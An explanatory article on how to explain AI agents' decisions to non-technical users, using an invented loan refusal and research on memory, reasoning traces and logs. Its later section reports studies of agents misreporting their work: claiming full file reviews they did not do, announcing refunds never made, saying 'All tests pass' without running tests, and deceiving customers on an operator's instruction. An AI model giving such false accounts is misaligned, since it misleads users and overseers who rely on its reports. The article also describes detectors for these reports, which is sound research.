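# Explaining AI agents to non-technical users: memories, tools, reasoning, and the duties in finance and healthcare

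## What an AI agent does and what there is to explain

An AI agent is a computer system, built around a language model, that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps. A language model alone only produces text, but an agent can also search a database, fill in a form, edit a file or make a payment. It can take many such steps in a row without a person choosing each one. Banking, insurance, healthcare and government are among the sectors now adopting agents, and Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transparency in Agentic AI* that these sectors also face the strongest demands for transparency.

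When an agent refuses a loan or cancels an appointment, the person who wants to know why is often a lay user, someone without technical training who uses the agent or is affected by its decision. Researchers in explainable AI have long worked on such questions, but mostly for systems that make one prediction from one input. Their work fits agents badly, partly because of how agents run.

Researchers have not settled on a single definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, included only products with four properties. Each product had to make consequential decisions without constant input from the user. It had to work towards a broad goal, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. (A tool call is one request by the agent to an outside program, such as a search, a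 database query or a payment.) It had to change things in its surroundings rather than only converse, and it had to handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. Staufer and colleagues caution that words such as "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computation and do not imply human-like intention.

### The agent loop

Underneath, an agent repeats one short cycle. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for Codex, a software-writing agent from the company OpenAI, where he works:

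1. The software around the model assembles a prompt, which is the text the model will read. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a request for a tool call.
3. If the model has requested a tool call, the software carries it out and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
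4. The model reads the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message instead of another tool call.

In Bolin's example, a user wants a diagram added to a project's introductory file. The model outputs a command to read the file, and the software runs it and adds the file's contents to the prompt. The run ends with a message that the diagram has been added.

The model only writes requests, and ordinary software carries them out on the file, the database or the bank account. That software can therefore keep a record that does not depend on the model's description of what happened. The model also retains nothing between rounds. Codex resends the whole conversation each time, including earlier tool calls and results, so the information behind any step came from either the prompt or the model's training.

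Long jobs complicate this because one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, part of which is encrypted. Anyone who later reads the full history sees text the model no longer had, and cannot see exactly what replaced it.

### Where memory enters

Memory is information from earlier sessions or steps that the software gives the model again as it works. Without it, an agent starts from nothing each time. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, carries two things from one session to the next: instructions the user wrote, and notes the model wrote from the user's corrections and preferences. The difference matters to an explainer because users can vouch for their own instructions but may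 never have read the model's notes.

Some agents fetch memories through tool calls. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers, gives an example in which a customer-service employee asks for help with a ticket. The model first requests a list of the files in its memory folder, and the application returns two names, one for a file on service guidelines and one for a file on refund policies. The model then requests and receives the guidelines, which include a rule to address customers by their first name, before it starts on the ticket. Only the application reads and writes the files, which remain available for later sessions.

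Other systems insert memories automatically. In a September 2025 blog post, the software developer Simon Willison contrasted Claude's visible memory calls with OpenAI's ChatGPT, which then placed details of past conversations at the start of every new one. Either product may have changed since. Unlike a memory that the model fetches with a tool call, an inserted memory leaves no such record, so a person would have to inspect the full prompt to find it.

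### Who writes which record

A run can leave several kinds of text behind, and they do not all have the same author.

| Record | What it holds | Who or what writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | Tool calls and their results | The surrounding software |
| Reasoning trace, also called chain of thought | Text that comes before the answer, and sometimes between tool calls | The model |
| Reasoning summary | A shortened version of the reasoning trace, which users see in its place | For Anthropic's models, a different model |
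| Self-report | The agent's closing message on what it did | The model |

The action log is the only one of these that no model writes. It can show that the agent opened a credit file at a certain moment and what the file contained, but not how much the file influenced the agent.

Companies that build on another firm's model may not have the reasoning trace, which seems like the place to find that out. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, another guide for developers, no setting returns the raw trace of a Claude model. Developers can ask for a summary, and on the newer models they get no reasoning text unless they do. They also hold an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they must pass back unchanged so that the model can continue its work. A lender with an agent of this kind could not show a customer the original trace.

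What users see varies by product. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025, 10 showed detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and 6 showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Their index covers only general-purpose products open to the public, so it is a poor guide to what a bank's or a hospital's own agent displays.

### How this differs from explaining one prediction

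A program that sorts job advertisements into IT and non-IT takes in one advertisement, x, and returns one label, y = f(x). An explanation can simply list the words that pushed the label one way or the other. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applied standard methods of this kind to this task. With a simple statistical classifier, the ranking of important words stayed much the same after small changes to the data (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means an identical order). The ranking was less stable with a small neural network, at 0.61.

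An agent's run has a different shape. Chaduvula and colleagues write it as a trajectory:

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here, s is the agent's state at each step, a is the action it takes, and o is what the action returns, such as a search result. Success or failure depends on the whole sequence, and an explanation has to cover why the agent chose a particular tool at a particular step, given everything it had gathered by then.

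To see where such sequences go wrong, the researchers took an agent's logs from 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking and cancelling flights. A separate language model read each log without knowing the outcome and marked which of six requirements the agent had failed to meet. The clearest sign of a failed run was that the agent lost track of the current situation, for instance by working from an outdated constraint. It did this in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. When it lost track, it completed the task 38% of the time, against 74% otherwise. The early steps often looked reasonable, but inconsistencies built up until the agent made a final tool call it could not recover from.

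Fifty tasks is a small sample, a language model did the marking, and the figures show an association without establishing a cause. (A companion test on 33 web-research tasks produced only two successes, too few for any comparison.) Even so, the airline result is a good reason not to explain an agent's decision by its last step alone. The researchers also found that scores across many runs could show which kinds of error were associated with failure, but not what went wrong in a particular run, which is what a customer asking for an explanation wants to know.

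An explanation may also have to cover earlier sessions, since a note from two years ago can affect today's outcome even if nobody mentioned it today. The work may also pass through several components or agents. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) says older explanation methods fall short for this reason. They look at one model at one moment, while the question may be which part of the system split up the goal or chose the action.

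Unlike a credit-scoring formula, which outputs a number that people must explain, an agent can output a decision together with a fluent paragraph of reasons. That paragraph may be a post-hoc rationale, meaning a justification that the model produces after the answer, or for an answer already settled. The stated reasons can also be false. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found systematic mismatches in strategy games between what agents said, the beliefs they reported and what they did.

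### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that caused the decision, and plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers were mixing up these two qualities and needed to measure them separately.

Suppose a man turns down a flat because the number on the door is 13. If he tells the landlord that the rent was too high, the landlord will believe him, so the explanation is plausible, but it is not faithful because the rent wasn't his reason. If he tells the landlord about the number, his explanation is faithful but not plausible, and the landlord may take it for a joke.

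Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. They imagine a judge who receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible explanation that the judge mistakes for the program's actual reasoning. An obviously bad explanation might have made the judge more cautious.

Users cannot judge whether an explanation matches a model's workings just by reading it carefully, because anyone who could do so would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users even if it does not match the model's workings. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional program that highlights random but meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this program because the highlighted punctuation would warn them off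 the wrong answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the program reached any answer.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, rather than perfectly faithful. Even that is hard to measure, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers use indirect tests instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) acknowledges that these rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

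### Three lay readers

Raza and colleagues expect people given an agent's output to ask why they got this result, how the agent arrived at it and what it means for them. Which question comes first depends on the person's situation.

The person who delegated the task, such as a traveller who told an agent to rebook a flight or a clerk who gave it a file to process, set the goal and usually receives the self-report. They mainly need to know whether the agent did what they asked and, on a long job, how far it has got. They can often ask the agent a follow-up question, which is convenient, but the answer is another account written by the model.

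The person affected by a decision may never have dealt with the agent and may not know that one was involved. For 21 of the 30 products they studied, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the system is an AI. People affected by a decision typically have no access to the log, the trace or the agent, and depend on whatever the organisation sends them. Raza and colleagues rank a usable route of appeal high among these people's needs, and in some circumstances the law entitles them to an explanation.

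The person who must approve an action reads the explanation before the action happens and can still stop it. In the index, some coding agents request confirmation before they edit a file or run a command, while some browser agents do so only for high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. HubSpot's Breeze, a business product, requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. An approver who sees only a payment request has to judge it without seeing the steps that led to it.

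One person can be in more than one of these positions. The traveller delegated the rebooking, may have to approve the fare, and will take the flight.

### An invented case: the refused loan

The customer, the lender and the agent in this case are invented. A customer applies to a lender for a loan of $8,000. The lender's AI agent handles the application and refuses it. In doing so the agent used:

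- a memory, two years old, that her income was $2,100 a month
- her credit file, which contains one late payment
- her account history
- the lender's lending policy.

Her income is now $2,900 a month. The agent's stated reason for the refusal mentions only the late payment.

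## What makes an explanation useful to a lay person

If an agent refuses a customer's loan application, she may want to know whether the lender made a mistake or what to change before she applies again. An explanation that answers one question may not help with the other, so the writer first has to decide what the reader needs to be able to do after reading it.

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) treat explanations of automated decisions as a way to help people act, not just understand. They propose that an explanation should help a person understand why the system reached its decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a better result in future. None of these aims requires describing the system's internal logic.

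With an agent, the reader may also have to approve a step, correct work in progress, or decide how much to rely on the agent.

| What the person has to do | What they need to know | Best moment |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or stop an action | What the agent is about to do, what it will cost, whether anyone can undo it, and what the alternatives are | Before the action |
| Correct the agent | Which facts and instructions it is working from, and what it has done so far | During the work |
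| Contest a decision | Which facts and rules the decision depended on, where the facts came from, and who can change the decision | After the action, while an appeal is still open |
| Try again | What would have had to be different, among the things the person can change | After the action, together with the decision |
| Decide how far to rely on the agent | What it cannot do, where it tends to go wrong, and how to check a result | Before first use, and again with each result |

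The loan customer has to contest the refusal or try again, and the agent's stated reason, the late payment, does not help her do either. She cannot undo a late payment, and she would not learn from the stated reason that the income figure is two years out of date.

### What people ask when they ask why

Miller (2017) wrote in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that most research on explainable AI relied on the researchers' own intuition about what makes a good explanation. He thought this was risky because the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other, and drew four findings.

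People ask why one thing happened instead of another. Miller calls the thing that did not happen the foil, and people often leave it unsaid. A loan applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may mean "instead of approving me", in which case the answer is in the facts of her application. She may also mean "instead of offering me a smaller loan", in which case the answer is probably in the lending policy. If the explainer guesses the wrong foil, the explanation can be true and still not answer her question.

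Foils also make explaining easier. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that the explainer only has to understand the difference between the event and its foil, not every cause of the event. This helps a lot when an agent has made hundreds of tool calls, because most of them would have been the same whichever way the decision went.

Miller's second finding is that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number, and certain biases influence the choice. A lender may therefore leave out many causes, but it also chooses which ones to include. Citing the late payment is convenient for the lender because that was the customer's fault, while the old income figure was the lender's. The lender should choose only among factors that made a difference to the decision. It can look for them with a removal test, which means running the agent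 again with one input changed.

Miller reports that people find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless a cause comes with it. If the lender writes that applicants with similar records often fail to repay, the customer still does not know what in her own record counted against her. Miller accepts that truth and likelihood also matter in an explanation.

Finally, explanation is social. People explain things in conversation and fit what they say to what they think the other person already believes. The loan customer presumably believes that the lender knows her current income, so a good explainer would start by correcting that. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) concludes that explanation systems have to be interactive. A letter can't be interactive, so its writer has to guess which alternative outcome the reader has in mind and give the reader someone to ask.

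These findings are about how people explain things to each other. Miller argues that they are a starting point for AI because people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and so expect the same kind of explanation from them.

### Saying what would have changed the outcome

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to be different. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a lender who tells an applicant that it refused the loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that with an income of £45,000 she would have received an offer. Their general form is:

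*The system returned score p because variables V had values (v₁, v₂, …). If V had instead had values (v₁′, v₂′, …), and all other variables had stayed the same, it would have returned score p′.*

Ideally the changes are as small as possible. This form fits Miller's findings well because it has a foil (the approved loan) and a small number of causes. It also leaves out the inside of the system, which may hold millions of interconnected variables that nobody could explain to a lay person.

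The main strength of this kind of explanation is that people can act on it. Suppose the loan agent approves the application when it is run again with an income of $2,900. The lender could then tell the customer that it used a monthly income of $2,100 and would have approved her at $2,900. She already earns $2,900, so the explanation shows her an error that nobody was looking for, and she only has to correct the record.

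According to Wachter and colleagues, a counterfactual explanation describes how a decision depended on its inputs and makes no claim about how the world works. In their example, a man might trust a woman more because she is a Capricorn. "If she were not a Capricorn, he would trust her less" correctly explains his belief, though star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness. In the same way, an accurate counterfactual can reveal that a decision followed a bad rule.

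One weakness of counterfactuals is that many are usually true at once. The customer might have received the loan with a higher income, with no late payment, or with a smaller request. Picking the smallest change requires somebody to decide how many dollars of income count as equal to one late payment, and Wachter and colleagues leave that measure open. They suggest giving several different counterfactuals, chosen with the person's circumstances in mind, and combining changes that are realistic only together, such as a higher income and a change of career.

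Some counterfactuals also involve things the person cannot change, such as her age or a payment she missed last year. These don't help her reapply, but they can help her contest the decision. An applicant who learns that she would have got the loan if she were younger may have found her best argument. A lender that tries to be helpful by reporting only changeable factors would hide this from her.

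Advice on trying again also goes out of date, because it holds only for the current decision-making system. If a lender replaces its model or rewrites its policy in the meantime, it may refuse a customer who has done what the explanation suggested.

### Levels of detail

The same event can be told in the vocabulary of the program, of its design, or of the service it provides. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, turn this into a method. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, and a BDI agent is a type of agent whose programmers write out its goals and plans explicitly. The running example is a toy household robot that fetches beer for its owner but must observe a daily limit from the Department of Health. When the owner asks for one beer too many, the framework has three ways to tell what happened:

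- **Implementation level, for developers.** Twelve entries follow the program line by line, with numbered reasoning cycles, plan options and internal actions.
- **Design level, for software designers.** The robot adopted the goal that its owner should have a beer, found no applicable plan, and handled the failure with another plan, named "too_much_beer".
- **Domain level, for end users.** The robot received a request for a beer, found that it could not satisfy the request given the daily limit, and refused.

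The last of the twelve implementation entries records that the program removed the goal because "the goal is achieved", although the owner got no beer. A developer would understand this, but a lay reader would take it for a mistake or a lie. An extract from a technical log can therefore mislead people even when every line is correct.

A domain-level explanation gives a lay reader the rule that decided the matter, in words they already use for the service. The reader can then accept the refusal or object to the rule, but may not be able to dispute the facts, since the example mentions the daily limit but not how many beers the robot had counted. Similarly, the loan customer could be told in a sentence that the lender used an income of $2,100 a month, recorded two years ago, with no mention of memory files or tool calls.

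Yan and colleagues also require every higher-level event e to rest on at least one event at the level below (bᵢ(e) ≠ {}, where bᵢ(e) is the set of lower-level events behind e). Someone who doubts a plain-language sentence can therefore trace it down to the log, but may not be able to do so with a fluent summary from a language model.

However, nobody has yet shown that the method works for lay readers. The prototype builds only the two technical levels, because the domain level needs knowledge about the service that the logs do not contain. In a short summary under the same title, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) still leave the domain level to future work but say the framework could be mapped to language-model agents. That mapping may be hard because a language-model agent's action log records only the actions and their results, whereas a BDI agent's log records which goal led to which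 action.

### What a retail agent left out

Lay people also need explanations during a conversation, when the agent asks them to confirm something. *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026; later retitled *Thinking Is Not Telling*) describes a customer who wants to return several items and cancel a garden hose she has just ordered. The shop can only cancel whole orders, and this order contains other things she wants to keep.

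One version of the agent had to write a private thought before every reply. It asked the customer to confirm that she wanted to cancel the hose, she said yes, and the task failed. The version without this step warned her that it could only cancel the entire order, and she left it alone. The first version's private thought did not mention this limit either, so showing it to her would not have helped.

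To see whether this was a pattern, the researchers tested seven language models with and without compulsory thinking on 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 224 phone-assistant tasks. A retail or airline run counted as a success if the final state matched the customer's goal. With compulsory thinking, GPT-5's success rate fell from 75% to 73% on the retail tasks and from 50% to 42% on the airline tasks. GPT-4o's fell from 64% to 58% on retail, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 58% to 20% on airline. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worse on retail but slightly better on airline.

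The researchers then split the agents' replies into single statements and counted those that gave the customer information. Nearly all the models gave less information when they were required to think. Many also wrote fewer long replies, but GPT-5 wrote about as many as before, so shorter replies alone do not explain its lower scores.

For the later version they sorted the information a customer needs before a decision into five kinds:

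- a correction of something the customer wrongly believes
- the options available
- rules and limits the customer probably does not know
- the consequences, such as the amount of a refund or a step that nobody can reverse
- useful facts that the agent has looked up without being asked.

The list included only information that would change or enable the customer's next action. Using this list, the researchers went back to failed conversations and rewrote one of the agent's replies in three ways. In one case, a customer wanted to return a hose and a backpack and exchange a pair of boots, all from the same order, but the shop's rules did not allow both a return and an exchange on one order. The first rewrite added that missing rule. The second added a fact from the agent's private thought, that the new boots were in stock. The third only made the reply longer and more polite. Across the cases,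 adding the missing facts helped more than the other two changes, which did little.

A language model played the customers in these tests, and real people might ask more questions. With a stronger model as the customer, GPT-4o's overall success still fell, from 56% to 51%. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and the tests used only one way to make a model reason, compulsory thinking through a special function, so the results don't show that reasoning makes every agent less informative. But they do show that an agent can have access to a rule and act on the customer's behalf without ever mentioning the rule. That is reason enough for an organisation to check its own agent's confirmation messages against the five kinds.

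### What builders want transparency for

An agent's builders usually decide what it displays. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of one large technology organisation for *So There's a Catch-22 Here*. All 13 had built systems in which several agents work together and also used them in their daily work. Eight had technical roles and five had roles such as product manager or designer.

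Many of them wanted transparency mainly to find faults. They wanted to see what information an agent fetched, why it picked a tool, and what information it had at each moment, since wrong information could enter at any of these points. Others wanted records for auditors, or open code so that outsiders could reproduce their results. One thought it was too early to offer ordinary users much transparency.

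When the participants did talk about users, they asked for simpler information. One said users did not know the limits of a tool, and another said companies list what a product can do but very rarely what it cannot. Several saw transparency as a way to build trust, such as through short summaries of how a system works and its pros and cons.

A lay person's needs only partly overlap with these. Both the developer and the loan customer would want to know that the agent used an old income figure, but the developer also wants to know why the software kept it and how many other applications it affected, while the customer wants her own case corrected. More trust in the agent is not always in her interest, because she needs to know when to doubt it. An explanation that makes people trust the agent equally whether it is right or wrong does not help her do that, so researchers test explanations by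 how they affect people's reliance on the agent.

They also need explanations at different times. The "catch-22" in the title comes from a participant who said that transparency is crucial for long-term trust, but that organisations first want proof that a system works. Another said that developers usually start to think about transparency when something goes wrong. Waiting until then may be tolerable for a team testing its own tool. But someone refused a loan by a trial system needs the reasons at once, and nobody can supply them later if the software did not keep the records.

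Naik and colleagues interviewed 13 people from one organisation, who cannot represent the whole industry. None was a lay user affected by an agent's decision, so the interviews are better evidence of what builders think than of what the public needs.

### Whether more disclosure is always better

One objection to selecting and simplifying is that whoever shortens an explanation can also hide things, and readers cannot ask about facts they have never heard of. On this view, the safest course would be to disclose everything.

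The retail tests give this view some support. When Li and colleagues told agents to disclose "as much information as possible", success rates mostly rose. GPT-4o went from 64% to 67% on the retail tasks and DeepSeek-V3.1 from 52% to 56% on the airline tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 58% on the airline tasks. The gains are small (four points on 50 airline tasks is two tasks), but no model did worse with the instruction in this experiment.

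The same research also shows the limits of the argument. The instruction pointed the agents to the current state of the database and any changes to it. When the researchers merely made replies longer or added the private thought, it helped little. Simulated customers also read every word of a long message, which real customers may not do. Naik and colleagues warn that the detail developers need can overwhelm or confuse users, and that the simplified version can leave out what an auditor needs, so an organisation cannot solve this problem by writing one text of medium length.

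It can keep the full record, give the lay person a short explanation first, and let them ask for the rest. The test from the retail study, whether a fact would change the person's next action, is a good guide to what belongs in the short version. For the refused loan, it might read:

> We have refused your application for $8,000. We used a monthly income of $2,100, which we recorded two years ago, and a credit file that shows one late payment. If either is wrong or out of date, you can tell us and a member of staff will look at your application again. You can also ask for everything we used.

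This message lists what the agent used without identifying which item decided the outcome. The lender would have to test that before it could honestly say more.

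## Reporting what the agent did, from its log and not only its own summary

The draft message to the loan customer lists what the agent used, so someone at the lender has to find out what that was. The agent's own report is the quickest source, but researchers have found several kinds of agents reporting work that never happened. The action log is better evidence, but someone has to explain its commands and results in terms a lay person can use.

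### How much a self-report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared self-reports with logs from 5,851 sessions in which software developers used coding agents on their own projects. The agents made 355,942 tool calls in total. The researchers measured omission, the share of logged actions that the report does not refer to:

Om(L, R) = 1 − (number of actions in L that a claim in R refers to) / (number of actions in L)

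L is the log and R is the report. Omission averaged 0.906 over the 5,115 sessions that had both, so reports covered an average of about one in eleven logged actions.

The researchers also gave a language model only the report and asked it to identify the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading, writing or running a command. They scored its answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with every missed or invented item. The average was 0.202, so the model could recover little of the log. Reports left out just as much whether or not the agent had kept to its plan.

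A summary is meant to leave some things out. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, and a report that covered every action would be as long as the log. The measure also gives every action equal weight, so leaving out that the agent read a file counts as much as leaving out that it deleted one. A high score shows that the report cannot replace the log, but not that it left out anything the reader needed.

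A second finding concerns the plan that many agents state before they start. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether reports resemble this plan (P) more than the log, using a measure they call repair:

Rep = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order, and |R| is the number of steps in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test. It reads, edits and reads again without running the test, then reports an edit and a test. Both reported steps are in the plan (2/2 = 1) but only one is in the log (1/2 = 0.5), so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

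Across 2,327 sessions, reports did not generally lean towards the plan (the median was zero). But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan (a correlation of 0.55). People who read only the report are therefore most likely to get the wrong sequence of events when the agent changed course. The measure is coarse because each report contains only about four claims, and it doesn't show what the agent intended.

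The researchers also tried to count false claims but could not do so reliably. They had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules could not settle, then judged 99 of those claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model accepted 67% of the claims, while the researchers accepted 36%. Agreement was poor (a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so they drew no conclusions from the model's count. In one claim they rejected, the agent had reported "All tests pass" although the log showed only text searches of the test files.

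This failure also matters for other research. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of AI research agents, points out that almost all the evidence against agents' reports comes from expert review or a single language-model judge.

### Claims of finished work

A short report can still be honest about whether the job is finished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents are honest about this, using a set of tasks called OverclaimBench. The agents were asked to review collections of files, for instance to audit the security of a billing service or to vet mathematical proofs. They could have finished, because every collection was small enough for the models to take in at once and the researchers did not break any tools.

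The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. One line was enough. They then sorted the runs that left any file untouched:

- Admission: the report disclosed that the review was incomplete.
- Omission: the report did not disclose the gap, but did not explicitly claim a full review either. (This is a narrower meaning than in the coding study.)
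- Overclaim: the report explicitly claimed that the agent had read files in full, and at least one of them was untouched.

Twelve models completed 1,140 runs, and in 67.9% of them the agent left at least one file untouched. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% had misleading reports. In 52.8% the report overclaimed what the agent had reviewed, and in 27.5% it omitted the gap. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6's misleading reports mostly omitted the gap, while Qwen3.8-27B's mostly claimed a full review.

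To see whether this mattered, the researchers had planted defects in the files for the agents to find.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 32.4% |
| Omission | 42.0% |
| Overclaim | 58.2% |
| Admission | 76.8% |

Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted gaps in what they had read missed the most defects, but their users knew that someone still had to look. A false claim to have read everything removes the user's reason to check, though it does not itself cause the agent to miss a defect.

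The 67.9% figure comes straight from the logs, but a language model sorted the reports into the three groups. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying the rates to all agent work, and a loan application with four sources is a much smaller job than a security audit.

An agent's report seems more trustworthy when it admits partial work or failure than when it claims success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents built other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports on building or improving an agent, all of which claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure. Even a true statement can mislead readers about whether the work is complete. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*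 (2026), an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done".

### Refunds, reservations and desktop tasks

Most of this evidence comes from software work, but non-technical users are more likely to meet an agent in customer service. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight models. In one type of failure, an airline agent tells the customer it has changed the reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of either.

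Such false claims ended 45% of the failed airline conversations and 48% of the failed retail ones. Most conversations succeeded, so the 616 false claims amount to about 6% of all conversations. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, they ended only 3% of failed conversations. This suggests that independent checks help, but Advani had only one such setting and does not treat it as proof.

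Agents that operate a desktop computer show a similar pattern. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 361 tasks, of which the agent failed 71. It claimed success in 64 of those failures and never said that it had failed. When it claimed to have finished, it was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 44.9% for a weaker agent. A claim of success is therefore more reliable from a better agent, but users could not depend on either agent to tell them when it had failed.

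Agents can also misreport their actions during a conversation. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a customer-service agent said in seven replies in a row that it was looking up or validating an account, but no tool ran while the customer waited. The model behind it made no tool call in 660 of its 1,452 customer-service conversations. The testing software may have discarded some calls, so the model may not be at fault.

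In a mortgage example from *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), an agent invented a link between two banking systems and blamed a delay on it. The falsehood can also come from the company. In one test in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the operator instructs the agent never to tell customers that a refund has been refused, but to say that the request is with the finance department, even though nobody has sent it there. A log would expose this too, because it would show no hand-off to finance.

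### Software that checks the report

An organisation with thousands of runs cannot check every report by hand. Advani found that having a second language model read each run works badly. He measured each checker by AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false report as more suspicious than a true one, where 0.5 is guessing. None of the five models tested got above 0.65 on the customer-service conversations, because they tended to take confident closing language as a sign of success. A simple program trained on word patterns reached 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks. When it flagged the most suspicious tenth of runs, it caught 72% of the false claims, but half of the runs it flagged contained no false claim.

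Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, look inside the model instead. Their system detects what they call completion unfaithfulness, which means that the agent did not complete the task as required but its report claims or strongly implies that it did. An agent that admits failure counts as faithful, and so does one that openly says it used a different source. (Faithfulness here concerns what the agent did, not the causes of its decision.)

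As a language model works, it produces long lists of numbers that represent the text it has read. MCAIR combines these numbers from the first step, the last few steps before the report, and the report step itself. A small statistical model, called a probe, turns the result into a risk score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the probe on runs they had labelled faithful or unfaithful.

On three small open models, the probe reached an F1 of 0.79 to 0.80 and an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.70 to 0.77 and 0.83 to 0.84 for the best language-model judges. The probe's score was often high while the agent was still working, so the system can step in and tell the agent to check its claims against the evidence. With a neutral prompt, this cut the share of unfaithful runs from 74% to 16% for Qwen3-8B and from 58% to 19% for Gemma3-12B. Simply telling the agents to be honest about failures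 cut the shares to 33% and 38%.

These are good results, but Xu and colleagues provoked the failures with missing files and restricted tools, so the rates do not show how often agents mislead people in ordinary use. The method also needs the model's internal numbers. A lender that rents a model from another company usually can't get these, so it has to rely on the log.

### From the log to a plain account

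A plain account takes six steps.

1. Collect the whole log, including the logs of sub-agents. A sub-agent is a helper to which the main agent hands part of the job, and the software may store its records separately. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to use sub-agents, the agents covered more files, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that stayed incomplete still had misleading reports, depending on the model. It is also worth finding out what the log misses. *WebChallenger* (2026) describes a browser agent whose history leaves out failed actions. A better model is *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a research assistant whose software adds one line for every action and never changes earlier lines. Each line gives the tool, its inputs, the time and the files read or written.

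2. Group the calls into steps the reader would recognise, such as "checked your credit file". Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, do this in layers. Their software joins each call to its result, then groups these pairs into phases such as inspecting, executing and validating. The researchers stress that the underlying records come from fixed rules, while a language model does the grouping, which is an interpretation. A reviewer must therefore be able to open any group and see the original entries.

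3. State what the agent changed, spent or sent. These facts should come before what it merely read. Fixed templates are safer than free writing here. The WebChallenger software fills in lines such as "Clicked" or "Entered value" after the action, with the text the agent really entered. If a language model has to write the account, *CoAct-1* (2025) has a useful set of instructions, which ask for side effects, errors and completed checks, and forbid speculation. A claim about a result, such as "the payment went through", needs a log entry that confirms the result as well as one that shows the attempt.

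4. State what the agent did not do. A log has no line for a step that never happened, so the writer needs something to compare it with, such as the user's request, the agent's plan or the organisation's own procedure. A statement of this kind is only safe if the log is complete.

5. Mark what nobody can undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by their effect on the outside world, from those that change nothing, through those that someone can reverse exactly, to those with no practical remedy. The name of the tool does not settle the matter. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated 536 tools on a five-level scale, but their experiments showed that recovery also depended on whether the software had saved the earlier state and what had changed since. For irreversible actions, an account afterwards may be too late. In one test in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*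 (2026), a model went ahead with a cancellation although a second record also matched the request. In 63% of the runs in which it acted, its final message mentioned the other match, but by then the cancellation had gone through.

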